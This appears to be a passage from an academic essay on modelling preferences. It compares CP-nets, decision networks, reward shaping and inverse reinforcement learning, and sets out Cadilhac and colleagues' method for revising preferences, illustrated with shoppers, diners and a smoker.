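Replacing the tables with numbers does not remove the problem. Suppose Ann and Ben both assign a value of 10 to reaching the shops and 0 to staying at home or failing to get there. Ben thinks he has a 0.9 chance of getting there in time by car and a 0.6 chance by bus, so setting out by car is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to him and setting out by bus is worth 6. Ann thinks her chance is 0.6 either way, but she also values a drive in itself at 3, so setting out by car is worth 6 + 3 = 9 to her and setting out by bus is worth 6.

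Both would give an interviewer the same answers about lotteries over car, bus and staying at home. For example, each is indifferent between the bus for certain and a two-thirds chance of the car with a one-third chance of staying at home. A UCP-net that gives the car 9 and the bus 6 describes both correctly until the news arrives. It records how strongly they prefer the car, but the total doesn't separate their reasons.

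The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* attributes this kind of confusion to treating utility and expected utility as the same thing. Both are numbers, but they are different quantities. In Ben's case, the 9 is an expected utility that depends on his beliefs about traffic and parking. Entering it in a table as the utility of "car" makes it look like a taste and keeps it fixed even if those beliefs change.

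### Rewards in a series of choices

The same thing can happen when an agent makes several choices in a row. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected total reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less.

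Cadilhac and colleagues take the reward function of decision theory to represent intrinsic preferences, since the agent can calculate how useful each step is from the rewards that follow. But a reward function can also contain usefulness, as *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed. If each state *s* is given any number Φ(*s*), called a potential, and γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) is added to the reward for every step from a state *s* to a state *s′*, where γ is the discount factor, the optimal policies remain the same.

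This follows from adding up the extra rewards along any path. The first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁). The two terms with Φ(*s*₁) cancel, and so do those for every later state. If the path goes on forever, or ends in a state with potential 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change that preserves the optimal policy is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

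Suppose someone can stay at home or walk to the bus stop, and from there can ride to the shops or turn back. There is no discounting. Giving the bus stop a potential of 10 and everything else a potential of 0 turns the first column into the second.

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Home to bus stop | 0 | 10 |
| Bus stop to shops | 10 | 0 |
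| Bus stop back home | 0 | −10 |

Under both reward functions, going to the shops gives a total reward of 10, and turning back or staying at home gives 0. If we read the rewards as a list of ends, the original ones describe someone who wants to get to the shops, while the shaped ones seem to describe someone who loves arriving at bus stops, hates turning back and has no interest in shops.

The penalty for turning back is essential. Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

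Klassen also considers setting the potential of each state to the highest expected total reward obtainable from it. After shaping with this potential, the highest expected total obtainable from any state is zero. The agent can then choose optimally by looking only one step ahead, because each reward already includes the value of whatever the step makes possible. The shaped reward function therefore completely mixes means and ends.

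The same numbers can even represent beliefs. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't. The second learner's initial estimates of the value of each action already include the potentials. The two learners make the same updates throughout, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. The behaviour of the visitor to the bus stop would likewise fit either someone who enjoys getting there or someone who initially expects it to be useful.

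### What choices can reveal

Although news about car parks can distinguish Ann from Ben, no news about buses can distinguish the two columns of the table. For example, if the bus breaks down and turns back, a trip to the stop brings a total of 0 in both columns. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the known result that rewards that differ only by shaping have the same optimal policies for any transition probabilities and starting point.

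The case of Ann and Ben is closer to a change that Skalse and colleagues call *S′*-redistribution, which alters the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps the action's expected reward the same. Ben gets 10 from a drive if he reaches the shops and 0 if he does not. Another driver might get 9 from the drive itself, whether or not she arrives. If the chance of arriving is 0.9, the drive is worth 9 to both of them. If the chance falls to 0.4, the drive is worth 4 to Ben and still 9 to her.

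Suppose we know only the expected reward of each action in one environment, and some actions then become more or less likely to lead to particular results. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any new values we give those actions, some reward function fits both the original expected rewards and the new values. So knowing that the car was worth 9 when parking was easy does not limit what it could be worth once the car parks are full. This result depends on allowing the reward for an action to vary with the state it leads to.

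An observer can learn more by watching the same agent in different environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attach rewards to states and let the observer choose the environments. Some uncertainty about the rewards always remains, because changing their zero point and unit never affects behaviour. An observer who can set up any environment can remove the rest with a small number of experiments, unless the agent is indifferent to everything. The Saturday with full car parks is an unplanned experiment of this kind.

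Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often but not always. They show that an observer who knows such an agent's complete policy in one environment could still assign any value to being in each state. For each assignment of values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. They describe the basic difficulty as having "to disentangle immediate rewards from future rewards", which is very close to separating ends from means.

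Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition under which observing two agents with the same rewards but different environments is enough to do this.

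These results are compatible with the claim that shaping is undetectable in every environment, because they also assume that a reward depends only on the current state and action. In the shaped column of the table, boarding the bus brings 0 if the bus gets through and −10 if it turns back, so no single reward for boarding fits both kinds of day. The original description still works under this assumption, because one can attach the 10 to doing the shopping after arriving. Observers can therefore learn more about an agent's ends from its choices if they assume more about what those ends can be.

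Questions can also reveal things that choices do not. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares fragments of a course of action, such as reaching the bus stop and nothing more. Suppose she makes mistakes more often when two fragments are closer in value, at a rate given by a known formula. With unlimited answers, her error rates determine the reward for every possible step. But this requires her to judge reaching the bus stop without considering where the bus would take her. If she could do that reliably, she could tell the interviewer what her ends are.

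### Storing ends and beliefs separately

A decision network, also called an influence diagram, distinguishes ends from means. It has a node for each choice, a node for each uncertain variable and a utility node. Each uncertain node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The utility node assigns numbers to combinations of things the agent wants for their own sake. An arrow from transport to arrival therefore means the choice of transport affects the chance of arriving. In Ben's CP-net, by contrast, the arrow into transport means his errand affects which transport he prefers.

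Ann and Ben now get different networks. Ann's utility node has 10 for reaching the shops and 3 for driving. Ben's has only the 10. They also differ in the chance of arriving by car, which Ann puts at 0.6 and Ben at 0.9. Suppose the news leads both to lower this chance to 0.4 and leaves the chance by bus at 0.6:

| | Car before the news | Car after the news | Bus, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
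| Ann | 0.6 × 10 + 3 = 9 | 0.4 × 10 + 3 = 7 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Ben | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Ann still takes the car and Ben switches to the bus. We changed one probability in each network and left the utilities alone. If the chance of arriving by car fell to 0.2, the car would be worth 5 to Ann and she would take the bus too. But her network would still assign a utility of 3 to driving, so she would still have a reason to take the car out when she had no errand, and Ben would not.

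Adding beliefs to a CP-net still does not let it tell an end from a means. Carla enjoys driving as much as Ann does and agrees with Ben about the chances both before and after the news, so she and Ben have the same tables and the same beliefs. But the car is worth 0.9 × 10 + 3 = 12 to her before the news and 7 after it, so she keeps driving when Ben stops. Telling them apart requires a record of what each of them wants for its own sake.

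A decision network can also calculate the value of intermediate steps. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that instrumental values disappear from a model that goes straight from actions to final outcomes, and return once the model includes the events in between. Suppose that Ben reaches the shops by car if and only if he finds a parking space. Finding one is then worth 10 to him, although parking has no entry in his utility node. If he hears that the shops are closed, the space is worth nothing. In the essay's example, a person pockets his car keys to go and buy chocolate, then takes them out again when he hears that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's supply.

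A careless modeller could misuse the format by entering 9 for the car and 6 for the bus in Ben's utility node, and the network would go on recommending the car after the news. To avoid this, the modeller has to know Ben's ends, which his choices on ordinary Saturdays do not reveal.

### Leaving means out of the model

A defender of CP-nets can reply that the modeller chose the wrong variables for Ann and Ben. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, distinguishes fundamental objectives, which people care about for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve fundamental ones. To find the fundamental objectives, an analyst keeps asking why something matters until the person has no further reason to give. On this view, only fundamental objectives should be variables in a model of preferences.

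The reply works for this example. If we add a variable for whether the person reaches the shops in time, the transport table compares car and bus with arrival held fixed. Ann still prefers the car. Ben is indifferent, because he cares about transport only as a way to get to the shops in time. Their tables are no longer identical, and transport can drop out of Ben's net. So the identical-tables argument applies only to CP-nets that leave out some of the agent's ends.

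But Ben's new net gives him no reason to take the car, because a CP-net leaves out how likely each action is to get him to the shops. If we add those probabilities, we have something like a decision network with a CP-net in place of the utilities. This is enough to work out what Ben should do, since he has only one end and should choose whatever makes it more likely. But after the news, Ann has to weigh her enjoyment of driving against a lower chance of reaching the shops, and a ranking doesn't show how much each matters to her.

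A CP-net also doesn't show whether its list of ends is complete. Ann may prefer the car, with arrival held fixed, only because it keeps her dry. Her preference would then disappear on a sunny day, and the modeller would need another variable for getting wet. Reaching the shops is probably a means to having dinner. An analyst with enough time could trace these reasons back to Ann's final ends, but CP-nets are meant for people who don't have the patience to do so.

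People also tend to state preferences about things they can choose, and these are often means. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that English uses the same word for wanting to save one's sister and wanting to give her penicillin. Economists have a similar problem with goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Some economists therefore combine preferences over goods with household production functions, which describe what a household can make from the goods. These functions are very difficult to determine, so the difficulty moves from describing preferences to describing what leads to what.

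### Wanting something on both grounds

Carla prefers the car both because she likes driving and because she thinks it is the more reliable way to reach the shops. Her preference seems to be neither purely intrinsic nor purely instrumental, which raises a doubt about the distinction itself. A format that labelled each preference as one or the other would misdescribe hers.

A decision network does not need such a label, because it separates her reasons. Before the news, the car scores 12 and the bus scores 6. Her enjoyment of driving accounts for 3 points of this lead, and the better chance of arriving accounts for the other 3. If she got bored with driving, the first 3 points would disappear. If a new bus lane made the two equally reliable, the other 3 would disappear. After either change alone, she would still prefer the car.

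The shares are not always so clear. Suppose that Carla enjoys a drive only if she gets to the shops in time, and that the enjoyment is then worth 4. The car is worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, which puts it 6.6 ahead of the bus. Without the enjoyment it would be 3 ahead, and without the better chance of arriving it would be 2.4 ahead. These add up to 5.4, and the remaining 1.2 comes from the two together, since a better chance of arriving is also a better chance of enjoying the drive. We could assign that 1.2 to either reason, so there is no single correct answer to how much of her preference is instrumental.

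People can also drift from one kind of reason to another. Cadilhac and colleagues mention people who become vegetarians for their health, miss bacon at first and gradually lose their taste for it. Halfway through, a person may be unable to say whether she avoids bacon for her health or because she no longer likes it.

In both cases the network still gives definite predictions. When the car parks are full and Carla's chance of arriving falls to 0.4, the car is worth 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 and the bus 6, so she takes the bus. If the vegetarian learns that bacon is harmless, whether she eats it again depends on how much she would still enjoy it. She may enjoy it a little, be indifferent to it or dislike it.

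## Revising a CP-net when preferences change: the proposal of Cadilhac and colleagues

A person's preferences can change while her beliefs stay the same, as when a vegetarian gradually loses her taste for bacon. Cadilhac and colleagues propose a method for revising a CP-net when someone acquires a new preference, whatever the cause. Their main question is which of her old preferences to keep.

Cadilhac and colleagues had in mind, among other things, games in which nobody can list all the possible moves. In the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, a player can offer clay for wood now and promise wheat later if the other player does not block her. The number of such offers is unlimited. The standard methods for finding the best move need a complete list of states, actions and types of opponent, so they do not help a player who receives an offer she had never thought of. Cadilhac and colleagues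 suggest that she work with a small model of the options she knows about and revise it when she encounters something new.

### Partial CP-nets and five requirements

A partial CP-net is a set of statements that describe a CP-net but may leave some of its arrows and table rows unspecified. "With fish soup, white wine over red" is one such statement. Many complete CP-nets satisfy it, including some in which the wine also depends on the main course. If the statements entail no order between two outcomes, the outcomes are incomparable until someone adds a statement that determines their order.

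Cadilhac and colleagues set five requirements for a theory of preference change. The first, which they call intelligibility, is that an agent can work out other people's preferences from what they do, in a form that helps it decide how to act. The theory must also support default reasoning, drawing conclusions from incomplete information and withdrawing them if they turn out to be wrong. Preferences must stay consistent, because an inconsistent set entails every ranking and so makes any action optimal. Changes must be conservative, removing only as many old preferences as consistency requires. The last requirement, which they call entropy, is that the theory allow preferences to change without conscious reflection.

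To predict someone's next choice from a partial CP-net, Cadilhac and colleagues complete the net by assuming that she is indifferent wherever information is missing entirely. This can make the net inconsistent. Suppose an observer knows that a diner wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, but does not know which soup she prefers. Entering a tie between the soups produces the kind of net that Boutilier and colleagues show to be inconsistent, so the observer would do better to leave the soup preference blank.

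### Which old preferences to give up

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, describes a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the food again, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. If she adds this preference to her old ones, they become circular. Removing only the old preference that directly contradicts the new one, Afghan over Chinese, does not help, because that preference still follows from the other two by transitivity. Some earlier rules by Cadilhac and colleagues, designed for tracking preferences in conversation, had this defect.

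Three complete rankings contain the new preference:

| New ranking, best first | Which of her two stated preferences it keeps |
|---|---|
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Afghan over Bangladeshi |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Bangladeshi over Chinese |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | neither |

The revision operator of Cadilhac and colleagues follows the theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It first changes the old preferences just enough to make them consistent with the new one, and then adds the new one. For the first step it uses resets, which are versions of the old net with some statements reversed. Among the resets that are consistent with the new preference, it selects those with the fewest reversed statements. If several remain after a tie-break, it keeps only what they have in common.

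The diner can accommodate her new preference by reversing either of her two stated preferences. These two resets have nothing in common, so the operator discards both old preferences and leaves her with only "Chinese over Afghan". This treats the old preferences equally but discards more than necessary. All three rankings in the table now fit her preferences, including the one that satisfies neither old preference.

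Sven Ove Hansson's 1995 model can avoid this loss. Cadilhac and colleagues follow it in preserving consistency and changing as little as possible. As Grüne-Yanoff explains, Hansson represents a person's preferences as a set of relations, and the person holds a preference only if every relation in the set contains it. To revise the set, one looks for relations that contain the new preference and differ from the old ones on as few pairs as possible. The first two rankings in the table each reverse two of the diner's three original pairs, and the last reverses all three, so Hansson's measure excludes the last. If the set consists of the first two, the diner prefers Chinese to Afghan and still prefers either Afghan to Bangladeshi or Bangladeshi to Chinese.

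A list of comparisons cannot express that "either … or". Haret and Wallner prove in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* that no conjunction of comparisons is true in exactly the two closest rankings. To write the revised preferences as a plain list, one must therefore readmit the third ranking or choose between the other two.

In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) decide which comparisons to keep by having the person rank them by importance. She starts with the new preference and restores the old ones in order of importance, leaving out any that would create a circle. If two conflicting comparisons are equally important, she loses both, as in the method of Cadilhac and colleagues. In their other paper, Haret and Wallner suggest that a person keeps the comparison she holds more intensely. A conflict like the diner's therefore has a unique solution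 only if we know something about strength of preference, though it is enough to know which preference is stronger, without knowing by how much.

### Is the smallest change the best one?

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Working out the consequences of a change takes effort, and so does getting rid of an appetite or a habit. A preference may also preserve the result of reasoning that the person has since forgotten. Finally, people need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans and to remain recognisably themselves.

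He also describes an exception, in which the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar because both have a Pakistani chef. Someone who comes to prefer Chinese food to one of them then has a reason to prefer it to the other as well. The ranking that keeps neither old preference may be the most sensible, although it changes the most pairs. Neither Hansson's measure nor that of Cadilhac and colleagues can account for this, because both count comparisons regardless of the reasons for them.

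The count also depends on how someone writes the preferences down. Grüne-Yanoff mentions a lunch menu with 23 dishes. Suppose a customer's preference table ranks them by 22 comparisons between neighbours, and she then decides that the last dish is better than the first. If only written statements count, as in the examples of Cadilhac and colleagues, reversing any one of the 22 is enough to accommodate the new preference. No comparison survives in all 22 resets, so she keeps only the new preference. If her table instead expresses the same ranking by listing all 253 pairs, the smallest resets all agree on the order of the 21 dishes in between, and she keeps those 210 comparisons.

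Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, avoid this problem by always counting the comparisons that follow by transitivity as well as the stated ones. Their algorithm removes a single preference, along with just enough others that it no longer follows, in time proportional to the number of options. To revise a set of preferences, one uses the algorithm to remove the old preference that conflicts with the new one, then adds the new one and everything that follows from it. For the menu, this moves the last dish to the top and leaves the others in order. For the diner, it also moves the Chinese restaurant to the top, but only because the algorithm follows a fixed rule, since moving the Afghan restaurant to the bottom would have been an equally small change. Alechina and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest change is NP-hard when one has to remove several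 preferences at once.

### The order of surrender

Cadilhac and colleagues try to break ties with information that a CP-net already contains. They give each variable a surrender value, which is 0 for a variable without parents and otherwise one more than the highest value among its parents. Variables that depend on each other in a cycle share a value. For the three-course diner, the main course has the value 0, soup 1 and wine 2. When two resets change the same number of statements, the operator selects the one whose lowest affected surrender value is higher. The diner would therefore give up a preference about wine before one about the main course.

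Cadilhac and colleagues assume that people hold on more firmly to preferences that depend on fewer other things. They compare this to belief revision, where a person gives up a belief in a contingent fact more readily than a belief in a law of nature. The order has some justification along a single path in the graph, because a CP-net already makes it worse to go against the preference on a parent than on its child, but it has much less between unconnected variables. For example, a man may prefer to carry an umbrella whatever else he does but care little about it, and this preference still has a lower surrender value than his preference about wine.

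The surrender order is seldom needed in practice. In an acyclic net without ties, the tables of different variables cannot contradict one another, so a new preference about soup can conflict only with old preferences about soup, which all have the same surrender value. Cadilhac and colleagues do not need the order in any of their worked examples, including the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's puzzles about a holiday and a market. The order can matter only if the new preference introduces a tie or closes a cycle.

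Goldsmith and colleagues proved that testing a cyclic net for consistency is PSPACE-complete. Tables that depend on each other can conflict through long chains of complete outcomes. Cadilhac and colleagues say that a program can test consistency in low polynomial time by following chains of comparisons, although the number of revisions it has to consider may grow exponentially. Their polynomial estimate is right for the order within one row of a table, but it does not cover conflicts between tables.

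### What the lemma guarantees

Cadilhac and colleagues state a lemma that lists five properties of their operator, each of which has a counterpart in the theory of belief revision:

- The revised net contains the new preference.
- It contains nothing that would not follow from adding the new preference to the old ones.
- If the new preference does not conflict with the old ones, the operator simply adds it.
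- The revised net is consistent if the new preference is.
- Logically equivalent new preferences have the same effect.

The standard theory also requires that the result contain all its logical consequences. Cadilhac and colleagues drop this requirement because they work with incomplete descriptions.

These five properties do not make the operator conservative, since a much cruder method also has them. That method adds the new preference if it is consistent with the old ones and otherwise discards all the old ones. Haret and Wallner describe an operator of this kind and show that it satisfies their version of the standard axioms. Any conservatism in the method of Cadilhac and colleagues must therefore come from the way it favors small resets. In the restaurant example, the two methods give the same result.

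### Discovering turmeric

Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea and fish to soup. She then eats a delicious soup and learns that it contains turmeric, which she had never heard of. She now prefers soup with turmeric to fish.

A Markov decision process has a fixed list of variables, so it would have to include turmeric before she knew that it existed. Hansson's model is more flexible. Besides acquiring a preference and giving one up, it allows a person to add an alternative or remove one. But its alternatives are complete, mutually exclusive options, and it does not represent beliefs. In the model of Cadilhac and colleagues, she can add turmeric as a new variable and make her choice of meal depend on it:

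| Variable | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | coffee ≻ tea | coffee ≻ tea |
| Turmeric | – | turmeric ≻ no turmeric |
| Meal | fish ≻ soup | with turmeric: soup ≻ fish; without turmeric: fish ≻ soup |

The old preference for fish remains in the row without turmeric. More generally, Cadilhac and colleagues prove that, for nets without ties, if a person's new preference reverses an old one under a newly discovered condition, the old preference persists when the condition does not hold. If she now preferred soup with or without turmeric, turmeric would not affect her choice, and she would simply have changed her mind about fish and soup.

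Other discoveries don't change any of the existing tables. If she discovers chocolate and likes it, but it doesn't affect her preferences about drinks or meals, she only needs to add a table for it. The same is true if she discovers wine and wants white with fish and red with soup, because her preference about wine depends on the meal, not the other way round.

In the story, turmeric goes well with soup but not with fish. The table for turmeric does not quite fit this, because it ranks turmeric above no turmeric whatever the meal, which entails that she prefers fish with turmeric to plain fish. Her favourite is soup with turmeric, followed by plain fish. These two dishes differ in both variables, and the only tables that fit all her preferences leave them incomparable. The example works if the variable means that turmeric is available, not that it is in the dish. The table then implies only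 that she likes to have turmeric available even when she eats fish.

### Giving up smoking

A person who is terminally ill can still prefer to be healthy, but she should not base her plans on recovering. Cadilhac and colleagues therefore combine a CP-net with a filter. The agent ranks the outcomes according to the net, removes those she believes will not happen, and considers the best of those that remain. If these all share a feature, such as not smoking, that feature is part of the solution. Her beliefs may include default conclusions, which she draws because she has no evidence to the contrary. When her beliefs change, the solution can change even though the net stays the same.

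Their smoker goes through three stages:

| Stage | Peace or nagging | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| At first | peace ≻ nagging | smoking ≻ not smoking |
| After deciding that peace matters more | peace ≻ nagging | with peace: not smoking ≻ smoking; with nagging: smoking ≻ not smoking |
| After losing the taste for it | peace ≻ nagging | not smoking ≻ smoking |

At first, her best outcome is to smoke in peace. She believes that her friends will nag her if she smokes, so the filter removes this outcome. The best remaining outcomes are to smoke and be nagged, or to abstain and be left in peace. Her tables do not rank these two, so she cannot use the filter to decide whether to smoke.

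She then adopts a new preference, not smoking over smoking when she has peace. The operator keeps her old preference for when her friends nag her anyway. Having peace without smoking is now her best outcome, and she believes it is possible, so she should not smoke. After some months, she comes to dislike smoking whatever her friends do. The operator reverses the remaining row, so her preference about smoking no longer depends on peace. Her beliefs have not changed. The method accommodates her change of taste but does not explain it, since the new preference comes from outside the model.

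The second stage is less convincing than the third. According to Cadilhac and colleagues, the smoker decides that peace is more important to her than smoking, and she still craves cigarettes. But a row of a CP-net compares smoking and not smoking with everything else held fixed. The new row therefore means that she would refuse a cigarette even if smoking it brought no nagging. Someone who still craves cigarettes and gives them up only for the sake of peace would more naturally have this ranking:

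smoking in peace ≻ not smoking in peace ≻ smoking with nagging ≻ not smoking with nagging

A CP-net cannot determine this ranking, because the two middle outcomes differ in both variables. Adding an importance arc from peace to smoking, which a TCP-net allows, would settle their order. The filter would then remove the first outcome and select the second. She would give up smoking without any change in her taste for it, and her later dislike of cigarettes would be a separate event.

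The filter also uses probability only crudely. Suppose it removes an outcome when the chance of bringing it about is below 5 per cent, and ignores differences in probability above that. A shopper would rather get to the shops by car than by bus, but she has a 6 per cent chance of getting there if she drives and a 90 per cent chance if she takes the bus. She still drives, because the outcome with the car passes the filter and remains the best. If her chance by car falls to 4 per cent, she takes the bus.

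A threshold causes further trouble when there are many outcomes. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 outcomes. If all are equally likely, each has a probability below 0.1 per cent, and the filter would remove every one. The logic of belief that Cadilhac and colleagues use prevents this because it requires beliefs to be jointly consistent. An agent who knows that one of the outcomes must occur cannot consistently believe of each outcome that it will not occur. But then belief cannot simply mean high probability, which is how they introduce it. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox.

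### When a means stops working

The filter affects only what an agent does. For preferences that serve a goal, Cadilhac and colleagues add a rule that changes the net itself. Suppose that a person has a goal *x* and that, given *x*, she prefers *a* to *a′*. She then observes some evidence *e*. Normally, she should reverse her preference if two conditions hold:

- *P*(*x* | *a′*, *e*) > *P*(*x* | *e*), which means that *a′* makes the goal more likely.
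- *u*(*x* and *a′*) × *P*(*x* and *a′* | *e*) > *u*(*x* and *a*) × *P*(*x* and *a* | *e*), where *u* is any utility function that agrees with the net.

In their example, *x* is going shopping, *a* is the car, *a′* is the bus and *e* is the news that the car parks are full. To test the rule, let us say that the shopper now has a 0.3 chance of getting to the shops if she takes the car and a 0.6 chance if she takes the bus, and that she is equally likely to take either. Her overall chance is 0.45, so the bus meets the first condition. The second depends on her utilities for shopping by car and by bus. Because she is equally likely to take either, it is enough to multiply each utility by the chance of success:

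| Utility by car | Utility by bus | Car × 0.3 | Bus × 0.6 | Preference after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 4.8 | bus |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | car |
| 30 | 24 | 9 | 14.4 | bus |

All three pairs of utilities agree with her old net, because the car has the higher utility in each. The net therefore does not determine whether she should change her preference.

The last row is the second row with 20 added to each number. This should make no difference, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. But adding 20 raises the product for the car by 6 and the product for the bus by 12, so the rule now favours the bus.

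The error arises because the rule leaves out the utility of failing to reach the shops. Suppose failure has a utility of 0 on the second row's scale, and so 20 on the last row's scale. The expected utilities on the last row's scale are then 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 23 for the car and 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 20 = 22.4 for the bus. The car is ahead by 0.6, as it is in the second row. So the rule can be trusted only if failure has a utility of 0 for both means of transport, and a CP-net cannot supply that information.

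A separate problem is that *P*(*x* and *a* | *e*), the probability that she takes the car *and* reaches the shops, depends on how likely she is to take the car. If she takes it nine times out of ten, the two probabilities are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. With utilities of 10 and 8, the products are 2.7 and 0.48, so under the rule she keeps her preference for the car. With the same utilities and chances of success, the rule reversed her preference when she was equally likely to take either. A habit of driving should not count as a reason to go on driving. Using the probability of success given each choice would correct this.

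The result can depend on how finely the net divides the weather. Cadilhac and colleagues define the utility of "shopping by car" as the unweighted average over all outcomes in which she shops by car. Suppose shopping by car is worth 10 in dry weather and 4 in rain, and shopping by bus is worth 3.2 in any weather. The average for the car is 7, and 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 is more than 3.2 × 0.6 = 1.92, so she keeps her preference. If the modeller now divides rain into drizzle and downpour, each worth 4, the average for the car falls to 6 and the product to 1.8. This is less than 1.92, so under the rule she switches.

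### Choosing the utilities afterwards

Cadilhac and colleagues know that many utility functions agree with the same net, and they let a person keep her old preference by choosing a function for which the second condition fails. They regard this freedom as an advantage because it compensates for the CP-net's failure to record the difference between ends and means and the strength of preferences. Ann, who enjoys driving, can choose the values 10 and 4, and so keep her preference for the car. Ben, who only wants to reach the shops, can choose 10 and 8, and so switch to the bus.

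It makes sense to allow this freedom, because people with the same table should not all have to respond to the news in the same way. But it makes the rule nearly useless for prediction. If Ann can choose her utilities after hearing the news, either response fits the rule, and her utilities only reflect what she has already decided. An observer who knows only her net, which is identical to Ben's, cannot tell what she will do. Yet the intelligibility requirement was meant to let people predict each other's choices.

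Ben's utilities are also odd. He does not care how he gets to the shops, so arriving by car and arriving by bus should have the same utility for him. The rule requires a higher utility for the car because his table ranks it first. But he ranked it first only because he thought it more reliable, and the rule already accounts for reliability through the probabilities. The rule therefore counts reliability twice, and may still favour the car when he would be better off on the bus.

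The first condition does not involve utilities, so it still implies that the shopper should not switch to the bus unless the bus improves her chance of reaching the shops. A more definite answer would require fixing her utilities, including the utility of failure, before the news arrives. That means asking about strength of preference, which CP-nets were designed to avoid.

### Counting violations

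Cadilhac and colleagues also rank outcomes differently from Boutilier and colleagues. Their main principle is that an outcome is worse the more preferences in the tables it violates. If two outcomes violate the same number, it is worse to violate the preference on a parent variable than the preference on a variable that depends on it.

For their own example, a flight to Hong Kong with one variable for day or night and one for stops, counting violations gives the same ranking as the original semantics. For the three-course diner, it also ranks the one pair of dinners that the original semantics leaves unordered. Meat with vegetable soup and white wine violates two of her preferences, since she wants fish soup with meat and red wine with vegetable soup. Fish with vegetable soup and red wine violates only her preference for meat, so it ranks higher.

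When a variable has two children, counting can contradict the tables themselves. Suppose a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. With fish soup she wants white wine and white bread, and with vegetable soup she wants red wine and rye bread. If the wine is red and the bread is rye, the two possible dinners compare as follows:

| Dinner | Violated preferences | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fish soup, red wine, rye bread | wine, bread | 2 |
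| Vegetable soup, red wine, rye bread | soup | 1 |

Counting violations ranks the dinner with vegetable soup higher. But the two dinners differ only in the soup, and the soup table ranks fish soup above vegetable soup regardless of the wine and bread. No utility function can therefore match both the table and the count. Counting cannot reverse a table's ranking in an acyclic net of yes-or-no variables where no variable has more than one child, because improving a parent's value removes at least one violation and creates at most one.

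The revision operator does not need the counting principle, because it works on the statements in the tables. The filter does need a way to rank outcomes, and its advice can depend on which one it uses. Suppose the three-course diner believes that the kitchen can serve only the two dinners that her tables leave unranked. If the filter counts violations, it recommends the fish. Under the original semantics, neither dinner is better, so the solution contains only what they share, the vegetable soup.

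## Probabilistic CP-nets: uncertainty about an agent that may change

A waiter who has served a diner only a few times cannot be sure of any row in her preference tables. A probabilistic CP-net, or PCP-net, lets him assign a probability to each possible ordering in a row instead of choosing one. Two groups published versions of PCP-nets in 2013. Cornelio, Goldsmith and colleagues (2013), in *Updates and Uncertainty in CP-Nets*, called ordinary CP-nets "inherently static structures" and wanted a kind that could change and express uncertainty. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks*, mainly wanted to predict an unknown customer's preferences from those of earlier customers.

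### A distribution over ordinary nets

A PCP-net has the same kind of graph as a CP-net, but each table row gives a probability distribution over the orderings of the variable's values. Choosing one ordering from every row produces an ordinary CP-net. The definition treats the rows as independent, so the probability of that CP-net is the product of the probabilities of the chosen orderings.

Cornelio, Goldsmith and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning with PCP-Nets*, a later and fuller treatment, give an example with two abstract variables whose numbers also suit soup and wine. The waiter gives a probability of 0.8 to the diner's preferring fish soup to vegetable soup. He gives 0.9 to white over red with fish soup, and 0.7 to red over white with vegetable soup. Eight ordinary nets are possible:

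| Preferred soup | Wine with fish soup | Wine with vegetable soup | Probability | Best dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | white | red | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504 | fish soup, white |
| fish | white | white | 0.216 | fish soup, white |
| fish | red | red | 0.056 | fish soup, red |
| fish | red | white | 0.024 | fish soup, red |
| vegetable | white | red | 0.126 | vegetable soup, red |
| vegetable | white | white | 0.054 | vegetable soup, white |
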